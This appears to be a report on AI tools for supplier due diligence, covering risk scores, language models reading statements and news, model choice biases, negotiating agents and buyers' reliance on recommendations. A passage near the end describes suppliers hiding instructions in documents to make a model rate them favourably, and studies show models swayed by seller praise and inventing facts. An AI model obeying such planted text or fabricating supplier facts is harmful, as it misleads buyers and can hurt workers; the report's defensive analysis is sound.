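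The problem predates current AI tools. Sarfaty and Deberdt (2023) similarly argued that the technical tools of the RMI, an industry body for responsible minerals, let companies shape what due diligence means and keep their suppliers at a distance. As a result, they argued, due diligence made companies look legitimate instead of holding them to account. Backer and McQuilla make a related point in *The algorithmic law of business and human rights*, treating the rating systems developing around modern slavery laws as a kind of private law.

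*No Walkovers*, from the British legal research institute BIICL, says AI tools should not decide whose concerns matter most, because that takes human expertise and accountability. But buyers who give up software still rely on such judgments. An auditor who spends the morning on fire exits and ten minutes on wage records has also ranked the risks, probably without writing the ranking down. Software at least applies one ranking to every factory, and its developers can publish it. EcoVadis, for instance, discloses how much the buyer's own spending and dependence count in an IQ Plus score. That disclosure lets a buyer object to the weighting or ask for a score without those factors.

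The objection is much stronger when the buyer doesn't know that anyone has made a choice. A company that sorts its suppliers by score may be letting a software developer decide whether passports matter more than overtime, which it would never knowingly allow.

### How Prewave infers what workers think

Due diligence standards expect companies to consult the people their business may harm. Software companies now offer to do some of this work. *The “Digital Turn” of Value Chain Due Diligence Regulation* (Eller and Duval, 2026) compares two ways of doing it.

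Some vendors survey workers by phone. In &Wider's surveys, which take about five minutes, workers answer 20 simple questions by pressing 1, 2 or 3, so they don't need to be able to read. Ulula, which EcoVadis has bought, uses text messages, WhatsApp and other channels. Workers give the answers, but the vendor chooses the questions, selects whom to ask and turns the answers into a grade.

The other way is not to ask workers at all. Prewave, an Austrian company whose customers include German firms subject to the supply chain law, collects social media posts, news reports and public databases. Its software looks for signs of trouble, sorts them by type of risk, links them to particular suppliers and sends the buyer an alert. Eller and Duval describe this as inferring workers' views from traces the workers have left online, using unknown criteria and weights. The workers may not know that anyone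 is using their posts this way, and they can't correct a wrong interpretation.

Suppliers can also improve their Prewave scores by uploading certificates, policies and reports. According to Prewave's help page, which Eller and Duval quote, a site with an accredited certificate "gets 100 for that category". This rule is public, but a buyer who sees only the 100 could mistake a certificate for a finding about conditions at the site.

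Eller and Duval argue that such a system favours harms that leave a digital trace. It can detect a strike that makes the local news more easily than low wages caused by years of pressure on prices, or a union's ability to speak for its members. Many tools also treat every problem as the supplier's. If the clothing company halved its delivery times and the jacket factory responded with forced overtime, an alert would name the factory, though the buyer's order was part of the cause. Eller and Duval also cite other scholars' warning that companies could use early signs of unrest to head off strikes.

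Eller and Duval based their study on public material, observation at six industry events and 12 conversations with developers, corporate users and regulators, and they call their findings indicative. They didn't compare Prewave's alerts with what workers at the same suppliers said, so their evidence concerns what the software counts as a sign of harm and can't show how often its alerts are wrong.

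Providers can make a good case for their products. If the clothing company interviewed 20 workers for an hour each at all 2,000 of its suppliers, the interviews would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of work for one person, before any travel or translation. Many of the early interviews would be out of date by the end. &Wider claims to work in 90 languages and dialects, and Ulula claims to have reached 4.5 million people at 4,600 workplaces. Monitoring software can pick up a complaint on the day a worker posts it, and workers may write things online that they would not say in front of a manager.

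Prewave says automation cuts a company's workload by a factor of 40 compared with manual questionnaires. Eller and Duval misread this as a claim to be better than consulting people in person. Prewave's claim is plausible enough if nobody verifies the questionnaires, but it doesn't show that the alerts are accurate or that they can replace a conversation. The buyer could use the alerts to choose which 50 factories to visit, and then talk to the workers there.

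### What an explanation can show

Some tools list the inputs that raised or lowered a score, often by calculating Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley devised the method in the 1950s to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. For a risk score, the inputs take the place of the members.

Suppose that a trained model, with only two inputs to keep the sums short, gives the jacket factory 0.40. The developers work out what the model would predict with less information:

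| Information about the factory | Predicted score |
|---|---|
| None (the average supplier) | 0.30 |
| Country only | 0.60 |
| Questionnaire only | 0.20 |
| Country and questionnaire | 0.40 |

The effect of an input depends on the order in which the inputs arrive. If the country comes first, it raises the score from 0.30 to 0.60. If it comes after the questionnaire, it raises the score from 0.20 to 0.40. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

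Country: ½ × (0.30 + 0.20) = +0.25

Questionnaire: ½ × (−0.10 − 0.20) = −0.15

The average of 0.30 plus these two contributions equals the factory's 0.40. Four inputs can be ordered in 24 ways, and programs that handle dozens of inputs use shortcuts.

Suppose the factory's manager lied on the questionnaire, and honest answers would have produced a score of 0.70. The explanation would still be +0.25 for the country and −0.15 for the questionnaire. Both figures would still describe the model correctly, because the calculation uses only the model and its inputs and doesn't check whether those inputs are true.

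The list is still useful because it shows the buyer which input to check. Without the questionnaire, the factory would have scored 0.60 and gone to audit, so the buyer should verify those answers before relying on the score of 0.40.

An explanation of a factory's score may not show that data is missing. In a simple weighted index, an input's Shapley value, which measures its contribution to the score, is its weight multiplied by the difference between the factory's value and the average. If the factory never answered a questionnaire and the software filled in the average, that difference is zero. A screen that shows only the most influential inputs would then leave out the questionnaire, although the missing reply is probably the most important thing for the buyer to know.

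Shapley values also don't show what would make a factory safer. Amazon's model, which is trained on audits, may list a gap in certification as a reason for a high score. A factory that gets the certificate may lower its score without changing anything for its workers.

### Accuracy and readable models

Developers can also use a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions. In 2019 George Baryannis, Samir Dani and Grigoris Antoniou compared readable decision trees with a method whose reasoning is harder to follow, using both to predict late deliveries in a real manufacturing supply chain. They concluded that putting readability first may mean accepting somewhat weaker predictions.

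Predictions of late deliveries are relatively easy to test, because a company's own records show which orders were late. Audit records are a much less reliable guide to labour abuse, so a complicated model that matches them slightly better than a simple one may only be better at reproducing the auditors' mistakes. A buyer who chose the complicated model would then have one that is harder to understand and no better at detecting abuse.

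The choice is also less stark than it may have seemed in 2019. Amazon's model is constrained so that a score can't fall when a risk factor gets worse, which makes a complicated model easier to check without reducing it to a short list of questions. Some commercial scores may not even need a complicated model. When Berg and colleagues tried to reproduce the investor ratings, neural networks did no better than weighted sums. That result concerns how agencies combine their data, not which method best predicts harm, but it is a reason to be sceptical of a vendor who says its formula is too complicated to explain.

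### What to ask a vendor for

A buyer can judge a score without seeing the vendor's source code. Five kinds of information would answer most of the buyer's questions, and a vendor could provide them under a confidentiality agreement.

| Ask for | What the answer might reveal about the jacket factory |
|---|---|
| The source and date of each input | The working conditions value comes from the factory's own answers, two years ago |
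| Which values the system filled in | The low media value means that nobody found any press coverage |
| The weights and thresholds | Without the questionnaire, the factory would go to audit |
| Test results for each type of harm | The vendor tested the tool on safety violations but never on forced labour |
| Changes between versions | The score rose because the vendor changed the software |

A software update can change a factory's score even when the factory has not changed. Suppose the score rises from 0.41 to 0.52 in the month the vendor releases a new version. The buyer should ask the vendor to run the new version on last month's data. If the result is 0.50, the software accounts for 0.09 of the rise and new information about the factory for only 0.02. Without this check, the buyer might demand an explanation from a factory where almost nothing had changed.

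According to Eller and Duval, Prewave and several of its competitors work with large law firms, which issue opinions that the products comply with the relevant laws. Such an opinion may help a company's lawyers, but it doesn't test whether the scores are right.

Buyers can't yet rely on a regulator to demand this information for them. Eller and Duval say that digital due diligence providers operate without clear standards. The European Commission has until 26 January 2027 to issue guidelines that cover digital tools, and Eller and Duval want them to specify acceptable methods and what providers must disclose. Drimmer expects customers, investors and regulators to apply pressure too, especially after something has gone wrong, when they will ask which warnings a company missed. A company that had saved only the final scores would struggle to answer, so companies should keep the inputs and version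 number with each score.

Small buyers may have too little bargaining power to get all this, but they can test the tool themselves. They can score a few suppliers they already know well and see whether the results make sense. They can also score a factory that gave alarming questionnaire answers, once with the questionnaire and once without, to see whether suppliers get better scores by not replying.

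## What changes when a language model reads the documents or makes the choice?

Companies use language models to read statements and news about suppliers, and increasingly to choose between suppliers or negotiate with them. A weighted index gives the same score each time a buyer enters the same data, but a language model may choose a different supplier when the same list is in a different order. It may also fill a gap in the records with plausible but invented details. Researchers have tested how models read real due diligence documents, but most experiments on how they choose involve consumer goods or software.

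### Checking modern slavery statements

The UK, Australia and Canada require large companies to publish statements on what they do about forced labour in their supply chains. *AIMSCheck* (Bora, Arodi and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of these statements at about 80,000. WikiRate took more than eight years to annotate 3,500 of them, so software that can read a statement in minutes is attractive.

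*Anti-Slavery Intelligence (ASI)*, by Gad, Elhabbash and Young, describes one such tool from Lancaster University. One of Google's language models reads a company's statement, including its tables and graphics, and checks it against 48 criteria, such as whether the board approved the statement and whether the company identifies migrant labour as a risk. A larger model then writes recommendations. The process takes about five minutes, compared with several hours for an expert.

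The researchers tested the tool on 95 real statements. Two experts from CCLA, an investment manager, had judged whether each statement met the 45 criteria that a reader can check from the document alone.

| Type of criterion | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core legal requirements | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Disclosure | 90% | 99% | 94% |
| Due diligence | 64% | 84% | 73% |
| Prevention | 69% | 89% | 78% |
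| **All** | **80%** | **94%** | **86%** |

Gad and colleagues value the high recall because overlooking a serious gap in a statement is worse than flagging a trivial one. But the tool's "positives" seem to be criteria that the company has met, in which case high recall doesn't show that the tool catches gaps. For the core requirements, the published accuracy of 96% fits the precision and recall only if nearly every check was positive. It is much more plausible that nearly all these companies got the formalities right than that nearly all got them wrong.

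If so, the high recall offers little protection against missed gaps. The due diligence figures, including an accuracy of 80%, imply that companies had met about 316 of every 1,000 criteria and failed 684. The tool would correctly mark 265 of the 316 as met, but it would also mark 149 of the 684 as met. A buyer would see 414 criteria marked as met, more than a third of them wrongly, and would miss about 22% of the gaps.

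AIMSCheck tests how well models identify which of nine legal criteria, if any, a single sentence addresses. Bora and colleagues gave some models extra training on Australian statements, then tested them on 50 British and 50 Canadian ones, about 6,500 sentences in total. These models consistently beat general models given only instructions and examples, and they lost little accuracy on the foreign statements. All the models had trouble telling closely related criteria apart.

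The system is also meant to separate measures a company has taken from promises and from admissions that it has done nothing. A company with a whistleblowing policy and one that hopes to write a policy next year may use almost the same words. Every British and Canadian statement in the test had at least one sentence about reducing risk, so a tool that only checked whether a statement mentioned the subject would have given all 100 companies the same mark.

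### Sorting the news

Relevant information is harder to find in news than in company statements, because most articles that mention a supplier have nothing to do with labour or the environment. To deal with this, Khadraoui, Cortina and colleagues (*Combining large language and deep learning models for media text classification*, 2026) propose a system that combines language models with smaller trained classifiers to find supplier risks in media texts. They compared 17 classifiers with the direct use of language models on four datasets. This comparison is useful because AIMSCheck's results suggest that a general model with good instructions isn't always best for a narrow task.

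For *Large Language Models for Risk Detection in E-commerce* (2026), Davoodi, Ginter and colleagues at the University of Turku collected 121 business news articles about five steel producers, including ArcelorMittal and Tata Steel. People labelled the risks in each article, and the language models GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3-70B then did the same after seeing a few examples. The models came close to the human labels overall, but they had difficulty with geopolitical risks and tended to attach too many labels. In supplier monitoring, each extra label could be a false alarm. The study also covered general business risks, such as price swings, so its results are weak evidence of how well the models would spot withheld wages.

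The models' summaries for managers stayed close in meaning to summaries based on the human labels, even where the models got some labels wrong. Davoodi and colleagues take this as a sign that the summaries can support executives. It could also be a problem, because a manager who reads a fluent and broadly correct summary has little reason to check the labels. If a monitoring system calculates its alerts from those labels, the errors will still affect the supplier's score.

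### Accurate readings of inaccurate documents

The tests on statements compare the software's answers with what a human expert concluded from the same text. Because the expert has not visited the factories, a perfect score would show that the software reads as well as the expert, but not whether the statements are true.

If the group that owns the jacket factory publishes a statement that no worker pays a fee to get a job there, the Lancaster tool marks the criterion on recruitment fees as met, as an expert would. The factory's migrant workers may still owe a recruiter a year's wages. Gad and colleagues show that the tool gave a score of 86% to the statement of a real company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London stock exchange. A buyer who fed that figure into a supplier risk score would be treating a mark for a document as a measurement of working conditions.

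The tool's developers warn that it may also be biased against organisations with less polished disclosures. Many suppliers will have no statement, because the British law applies only to organisations with a turnover above £36 million. A workshop with twelve employees is far below that threshold, so a model asked about it may have nothing to read.

### Invented answers

When a language model lacks a fact, it can say so or it can guess. Its guesses are usually as fluent as its correct answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from a benchmarking firm, measures how often models guess on factual questions about business, law, health and other fields. It calculates a "hallucination rate":

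hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate excludes correct answers, so it describes only what a model does when it fails to answer correctly. In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of the models tested, at 4%, followed by its Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly but was not among the three models with the lowest rates, so a buyer can't assume that a more accurate model guesses less.

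Some leading models have guessed far more often, and the rate can change sharply from one version to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on an earlier edition of the test, which had some easier questions. If a vendor swaps the model inside a product, the company using it may unknowingly get one that guesses much more or less often.

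Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions about a supplier list correctly. The first gives wrong answers to 51% of the other 40, or about 20, so the buyer receives about 80 answers and a quarter of them are false. The second gives wrong answers to only 4% of the 40, or one or two, and leaves most of the others unanswered.

These habits have different consequences for a supplier with no file. A model that guesses might, when asked whether the jacket factory holds its workers' passports, write that there is no sign of it. If the software turned that sentence into a questionnaire value of 0.2, the factory would score 0.41 and pass without an audit, as it did with its own reassuring answers. The model would in effect be imputing the missing answer, but without a rule that anyone could look up. It could also guess that the factory does hold passports, and the factory would then have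 to answer an allegation that nobody had made.

When a model leaves a field blank because it can't find an answer, the company still needs a rule for blanks. If the company treats "nothing found" as "no problem", it clears the factory, just as it did when the model guessed. The advantage of a blank over a guess is that the buyer can see that information is missing and choose how to handle it.

The test measures how well models recall facts, whereas a sourcing tool would normally give the model documents to work from, which should reduce guessing. Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Can large language models evaluate suppliers’ qualifications of complex production lines?*, applying ChatGPT and GLM, a Chinese model, to data from a large Chinese manufacturer. Their system retrieves relevant material before the model reasons step by step towards a rating, and they report that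 the ratings were accurate. The study covers real suppliers, but it rates their fitness for complex production, not their treatment of workers.

Retrieval helps only when the search can find documents about the supplier. If a workshop has no website, the search may return a company with a similar name, and the model may describe the wrong firm in detail. Buyers can require the model to attach the passage behind each answer, as the Lancaster tool does, and reject answers without one. They can also check whether the tool is guessing by entering the names of five companies that don't exist and seeing whether it returns profiles without warning that it found no match.

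### Ratings, prices and the order of the list

A buyer who lets a model choose between suppliers needs to know what influences its choices. The largest experiment on this comes from consumer shopping. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose between two similar products in a simulated online shop, in more than 80,000 trials. They varied the price, the customer rating, the order of the products, and short promotional messages such as "This product is a best seller!" For comparison, 30 people made 50 choices each.

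For 14 of the 17 models, a higher rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by roughly 30 to 80 percentage points, compared with 5 points for the human participants. When the researchers paired products with equal ratings, price often determined the choice. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, became 93 points more likely to choose the cheaper product. The effect of order varied between models. GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose the product it saw first, while Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the second.

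Cherep and colleagues write that the models were more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured, but their table doesn't quite support this. In the only condition that people also faced, promotional messages moved people by 9.9 points and moved nine of the 17 models by less. The much larger effects on models came from trials in which the researchers had equalised ratings and prices, and they have no human figures for those trials. The evidence that models over-rely on ratings is much stronger.

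The models also let a stated preference outweigh almost everything else. When the instructions described a user on a tight budget, the models chose almost entirely on price. A sourcing agent with the same habit, told to watch costs and consider labour risk, might only watch costs. The experiment didn't include that case, and factories differ in more ways than toasters do. But as an input to a model, a supplier risk score would be much like a product rating. If a small difference in scores decided the model's choice, a rough number would have far more influence than its accuracy justifies.

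### Praise from the seller

In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) studied how models choose between software tools, such as a weather service or an email sender. Choosing software tools is very different from choosing garment factories, but in both cases the provider writes its own description.

Wang gave two small OpenAI models pairs of tool descriptions that differed in one respect. Adding four kinds of praise with no checkable facts raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points, for example from 50% to about 93%. Adding a verifiable specification helped no more than adding a single superlative such as "world-class". When the two descriptions were identical, the models picked the first one about 86% of the time.

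Praise could also lead a model to choose a tool that couldn't do the job, but only when the tool's numerical limit was too low. The smaller model chose such a tool in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with it. It never chose one that covered the wrong region or language. The hardest cases required comparing different units, such as a five-minute task and a limit in seconds. Supplier files contain many such numbers, from weekly hours to emissions per kilogram, so a model might be easier to mislead about excessive overtime than about a missing certificate. No experiment seems to have tested that directly.

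Warning the models that some descriptions might be commercial had little effect on four of the five that Wang tried. Replacing the descriptions with fixed fields and no sales text worked better, raising the smaller model's correct choices on numerical limits from 49% to 88%. The main results come from two small models, and Wang regards them as provisional until independent raters have checked the wording of the praise. A wider exploratory test of five models found an effect in the same direction, though it was weakest for Claude.

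### Familiar sources

Models may also favour an option because of the website it comes from. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers, and let them search the web. To separate the effect of the source from that of the item's quality, the researchers compared items that met the same requirements and rotated each list so that every item appeared once in every position.

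Every model favoured some sources and avoided others. In some pairs, one item met one requirement fewer than the other. When the worse item came from a source the model preferred and the better one from a source it avoided, the model chose the worse item 68% of the time at the median. With the sources reversed, it chose the worse item 2% of the time. Putting a preferred source's name on the same item also made the model more likely to choose it, so the name itself had an effect.

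In a supplier search, the sources would be trade directories, online marketplaces, rating platforms and factories' own websites. A model could pass over a good workshop listed only in a regional directory and choose a worse factory from a famous marketplace. This is an extrapolation from hotels and shopping, but it is more plausible because models seemed to rely on preconceptions about the source when information was missing. Supplying the information weakened the preference. Small suppliers would then be the most likely to lose out, because their records have the most gaps.

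A second model may not correct the first. For 10 of the 12 most common sources, no model favoured a source that another avoided, so two models that give a buyer the same answer may share a bias. Reordering the list is a better check on position effects. If the preferred factory changes with the order, the evidence isn't determining the choice. Hiding the sources' names when the model chooses would also remove part of its bias for or against particular sources.

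### Bargaining over the contract

Only one of the main experiments on choice concerns supply contracts. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models acting as buyer and seller, which had to agree on a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knew how strong demand was. Liang and Xu compared the results with the game-theoretic solution for fully rational parties.

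The models reached a deal in 98.9% of cases, but how they split the surplus, the total gain from the deal, depended on who had made the model. When both sides used models from the same maker, buyers received an average of 40% with OpenAI, 50% with Google and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. On a contract with a surplus of 100,000 euros, switching from OpenAI's models to Qwen would move 30,000 euros from the seller to the buyer. More capable models did not always get a larger share. The strongest Qwen model did worst as a seller against other makers' models, keeping only 27%.

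Among the models' own features, the maker was the best predictor of the split, but the instructions mattered far more. How patient each side was told to be accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment could explain. A buyer could therefore push a supplier into a worse deal by changing one setting, without anyone in the company deciding to pay less.

Weaker models sometimes agreed to contracts that lost money for one party. This happened in 19.2% of negotiations at the lowest of three capability levels, 0.6% at the middle level and none at the top. A simple check that both sides make a profit would catch such contracts. Liang and Xu deliberately left out safeguards of this kind, along with the cost databases and human approval used with commercial systems, so these losses should be rarer in practice.

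The contract in the experiment also had no terms for wages, delivery times or emissions. The experiment shows how models divide money between a buyer and a supplier, and any effect on workers would depend on what the supplier did with a smaller share. The buyer's due diligence team should still care about the result, because a contract priced below the cost of production is itself a labour risk.

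### Documents written for the model

Suppliers already publish policies partly because scoring tools check for them. Language models make this easier and more flexible. A supplier can ask a chatbot for a statement that addresses every likely criterion in the confident tone that Wang found effective. It can then try several versions on a public model and keep the one that gets the highest rating, without knowing the vendor's secret weights.

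Much of this is legitimate. The Lancaster tool identifies which criteria a company's statement misses and recommends actions to take within three, six or twelve months. A company may respond by setting up a complaints channel for workers, or just by adding a paragraph about one. If the channel is described equally well in either case, the statement gains the same marks.

Some suppliers may hide text in their documents that is meant only for the language model, such as an instruction to rate the company favourably. This could work because the model receives both its instructions and the supplier's document as text, and may not reliably tell them apart.

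Wang's results suggest a partial defence. One program could extract facts such as working hours, wages and certificate numbers into fixed fields, and the model that compares suppliers would receive only those fields. Hidden instructions could still affect the extracting program, because it reads the original document, and a supplier could still lie about its working hours. But an auditor can check a claimed 48-hour week against time cards, which isn't possible with a phrase like "a world-class employer".

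### From recommendation to order

Liang and Xu report that Walmart uses software agents from a firm called Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that Boeing and BP use similar services. Such agents let companies bargain with suppliers that no human buyer had time for, but they also repeat any systematic error across all those contracts.

An agent that can place orders shortens the time between an error and its effect. Suppose that at 9:00 a.m. a news-monitoring program wrongly links the jacket factory to a report about unpaid wages. A buyer who saw the alert after lunch might phone the factory and learn that the report concerned another firm with a similar name. An agent could have moved the order for 50,000 jackets to a competitor by 9:05, and correcting the factory's score that afternoon would not cancel the competitor's contract.

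Errors can also build up because an agent often performs several steps that people once did separately. If it reads a document, matches it to a supplier and ranks the candidates, and each step is independently correct 95% of the time, all three are correct only 86% of the time. When people did the work, each handover gave someone a chance to notice that the factory in the report was in the wrong country. An agent that goes straight from the news story to the purchase order gives no one that chance unless the company adds a pause for review.

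## Do buyers rely on recommendations too much or too little?

When a buyer makes the final decision, a wrong recommendation does harm only if the buyer follows it. But the buyer can also make things worse by rejecting a correct recommendation. Research in other fields has found that people make both mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount a recommendation because it comes from software, even when the software is more accurate than the person.

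Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which buyers receive a mix of right and wrong supplier risk scores and decide which to follow. Any answer for sourcing must therefore rely on studies of similar tasks and on what buyers have reason to do.

### Four outcomes and one misleading number

| | Buyer follows it | Buyer rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Sound use | Under-reliance |
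| **Recommendation is wrong** | Over-reliance | Sound correction |

A company can easily count how often its buyers agree with a tool, but that count combines cases where they were right to agree with cases where they relied on the tool too much. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Eight of them reported agreement rates, which have the same limitation.

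Suppose two of the clothing company's buyers, Lena and Tom, each assess the same 100 factories. They first decide on their own whether a factory is safe to approve, then see the tool's recommendation and decide again. Later checks establish which factories were safe. Before seeing the recommendations, each buyer is right about 70 factories, and the tool is right about 80.

| Before the buyer sees the recommendation | Factories | Lena's final decision is right | Tom's final decision is right |
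|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer and tool both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Buyer wrong, tool right | 20 | 14 | 7 |
| Buyer right, tool wrong | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Buyer and tool both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **83** | **69** |

Lena and Tom each change their minds 15 times and end up agreeing with the tool on 85 factories. But Lena does better than the tool, while Tom does slightly worse than he did without it.

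Two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 pick up the difference:

Relative AI reliance = cases where the buyer switches to the tool's right answer ÷ cases where the buyer was wrong at first and the tool was right

Relative self-reliance = cases where the buyer keeps a right answer ÷ cases where the buyer was right at first and the tool was wrong

Lena scores 70% (14 of 20) on the first measure and 90% (9 of 10) on the second. Tom scores 35% and 20%. A buyer who always followed the tool's recommendations would score 100% and 0%, and would be right about 80 factories.

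These measures leave out the ten factories where buyer and tool were both wrong from the start. These may be the most worrying cases in sourcing, because buyers and tools often rely on the same documents, and a well-written policy can lead both to rate a factory too highly. The measures also require buyers to record a judgment before they see the score. Twenty of the 22 experiments worked that way, but a buyer who opens a dashboard sorted by risk sees the score before making a judgment.

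The answer also depends on what counts as a correct recommendation. In the example of 2,000 suppliers, a buyer who dismissed every flag would be right about six in seven of the flagged factories, but would miss every violator the tool had found. A recommendation to audit a factory can be good advice even when the audit finds nothing.

### What researchers have tested in procurement

Researchers have compared AI with procurement staff more often than they have observed staff using it. Finnegan McKinley, Anne Dohmen and Vincent Castillo had three language models score 123 bids for 31 IT projects in the US state of Ohio, according to Supply Chain Now's *AI Is Good at Picking Qualified Suppliers*. The models agreed fairly well with experienced professionals on whether a bid met the technical requirements. But when the researchers reran a model on the same bid, its scores for the bidder's strategy,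 experience or claims of innovation could change noticeably. The study doesn't show whether the models or the professionals were right, because it used the professionals' own scores as the standard. It also doesn't show what the professionals would have done with the models' advice.

Other procurement experiments studied how suppliers behave. *AI and Procurement* describes a field experiment on the prices that suppliers quote to chatbots and human buyers. In *Brave new procurement deals*, students and professional negotiators played suppliers bargaining with a chatbot. Burger, Nitsche and Arlinghaus (2023), in *Hybrid intelligence in procurement*, studied people and AI working together, including on supplier selection. They conclude that having people and AI take turns improves cost, time and quality, but their evidence is four case studies, which can't show how often buyers follow bad advice.

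The most relevant experiments with managers study sales forecasts, which determine how much a company makes or buys. Forecasting sales is still quite different from assessing labour risk, mainly because forecasters soon learn what the actual sales were.

### Why a buyer might stop checking

If a tool is usually right, most checks of its recommendations find no errors. In the same example, a buyer who re-examined all 1,772 cleared suppliers would be looking for 8 violators. Amazon's managers spend up to four hours on an audit report, and at four hours a file the job would take the buyer about three and a half years. Most people would probably start reading faster after the first hundred clean files.

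Accepting some recommendations without checking them is a sensible use of time. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people weigh the effort of checking against the value of a right answer, and over-rely less when a mistake would hurt them more. In sourcing, though, mistakes mostly harm someone other than the buyer, who has to do the checking.

The score can also affect how a buyer interprets later information, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A buyer who sees a score of 0.41 may attribute a vague answer about overtime at the jacket factory to poor English, but may see the same answer as evasion if the score is 0.66. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* describes two online experiments on a related effect, with 104 and 408 participants and no AI. They examined how a supplier's high or low past score in one area affects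 the ratings it gets in others.

However, not everyone who follows a bad recommendation is biased. In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins criticises an experiment whose participants learned that an AI was 85% accurate and saw it perform at about that level in training. The experimenters then reversed eight of its 36 test predictions, which cut its accuracy to 58%. Collins is reluctant to call it bias when people act on information designed to deceive them. Similarly, a buyer who trusts a tool because its vendor overstated its accuracy has made a reasonable inference from an inaccurate figure.

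A clearer case of over-reliance comes from schools. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Rigissa Megalokonomou and two colleagues showed more than 1,300 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a wrong grade. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI had. When the grade was too generous, both groups corrected it about equally often. When it was too harsh, teachers corrected it less often if they thought it came from an AI. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge the harsh AI grade. A company therefore can't assume that hiring technically skilled buyers will solve the problem.

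If buyers behaved like these teachers, they would accept false alarms from an automated system more often than from a colleague. But buyers may behave differently, because accepting a false alarm may lose them a cheap supplier, while a teacher gains nothing from a harsh or generous grade.

### Whether a score protects the buyer from blame

A buyer can point to a documented score if a factory is later found to use forced labour. INFORMS's *Why Supply Chains Still Need Humans in the AI Era* argues that employees may follow an algorithm in supplier selection because this feels safer than challenging it, whether or not they trust it. Procurement Magazine (2026) cites an industry report in which executives expect AI risk summaries to provide "board defensibility", among other things. Neither source tests how buyers behave.

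*Managerial advice-taking*, by Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, reports an experiment whose result complicates the argument. In it, 143 managers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland played the head of a business that makes walking aids. Each received a sales forecast from either a marketing expert or an AI and could adjust it. The researchers had deliberately made the forecast bad. Managers whose final forecast missed by more than 10% had to write a justification to the board. In two of the four groups, however, managers who left the forecast unchanged were exempt, so they could in effect blame the adviser.

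| Adviser | Average adjustment, no excuse available | Average adjustment, excuse available |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing expert | 5.05% | 2.76% |
| AI | 5.18% | 5.99% |

When managers could blame an expert for a bad forecast, they corrected it less, and their average error rose from about 17.0% to 18.4%. But they corrected it about as much as before when they could blame an AI, and their error stayed at 17.0%. Aschauer and colleagues suggest that managers doubt their superiors will accept an AI as an excuse. Managers who felt more comfortable interacting socially with an AI were more willing to shift blame to it.

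The evidence is fairly weak. The difference between expert and AI just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). Excluding participants who failed questions about the task cut the sample from 225 to 143, leaving 23 and 33 people in the groups with an excuse and 43 and 44 in the others. If more people were excluded from some groups than from others, the groups may no longer be comparable. The penalty was also much milder than a real scandal, since it was only a text of at least 200 characters.

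A supplier score may also protect a buyer from blame better than the AI in this experiment. The score comes from a vendor the company chose, under a procedure the company approved, so the buyer can say "I followed the process" without blaming a machine. This seems likely, but it needs to be tested in an experiment with real buyers.

### What makes people reject good advice

*Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026), the largest supply chain study of reliance, found the opposite problem from the one in the schools. It drew on two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI-based one. Planners lowered forecasts that were too high and raised those that were too low. They made larger adjustments after an AI's errors than after equally large errors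 by a traditional model. The researchers think people expect more from AI, so its mistakes disappoint them more.

A strong reaction to an error can be justified, since the system may have become worse. McKinley and colleagues also found that planners made smaller adjustments as the forecasts improved, so they were responding to the performance they saw rather than rejecting AI on principle.

Some people discount algorithmic advice before they have seen it fail. In the scenario experiment in *Do managers trust AI?*, managers preferred advice from people to advice from AI. Al Hussari, Brück and colleagues varied the adviser and the quality of the advice in a laboratory experiment. Good advice from an algorithm improved decisions, but by less than it could have, because participants thought less of an algorithm than of a human adviser. Bad advice left participants worse off than no advice, so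 simply encouraging people to trust the software isn't a safe solution.

The preference for human help can disappear when the incentives change. In *Humans’ Use of AI Assistance*, participants who lost money for poor performance delegated to people and to AI at similar rates. The main obstacle to using algorithmic advice may also be reluctance to ask for it. FM magazine's *Mitigating algorithm aversion for internal investment decisions* describes an experiment in which almost 80% of the participants who asked for algorithmic advice took some account of it. Explaining the general benefits of such advice made people more willing to use it. Buyers usually see the score on the screen without asking, so this form of aversion may matter less in sourcing.

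According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of their own reading. A buyer can make the second mistake when both the buyer and the tool have relied on the same certificate, by counting their agreement as two pieces of evidence instead of one.

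### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments from many fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They used Hedges' g, which puts different measures of performance on one scale:

g = (average result of one group − average result of the other) ÷ standard deviation

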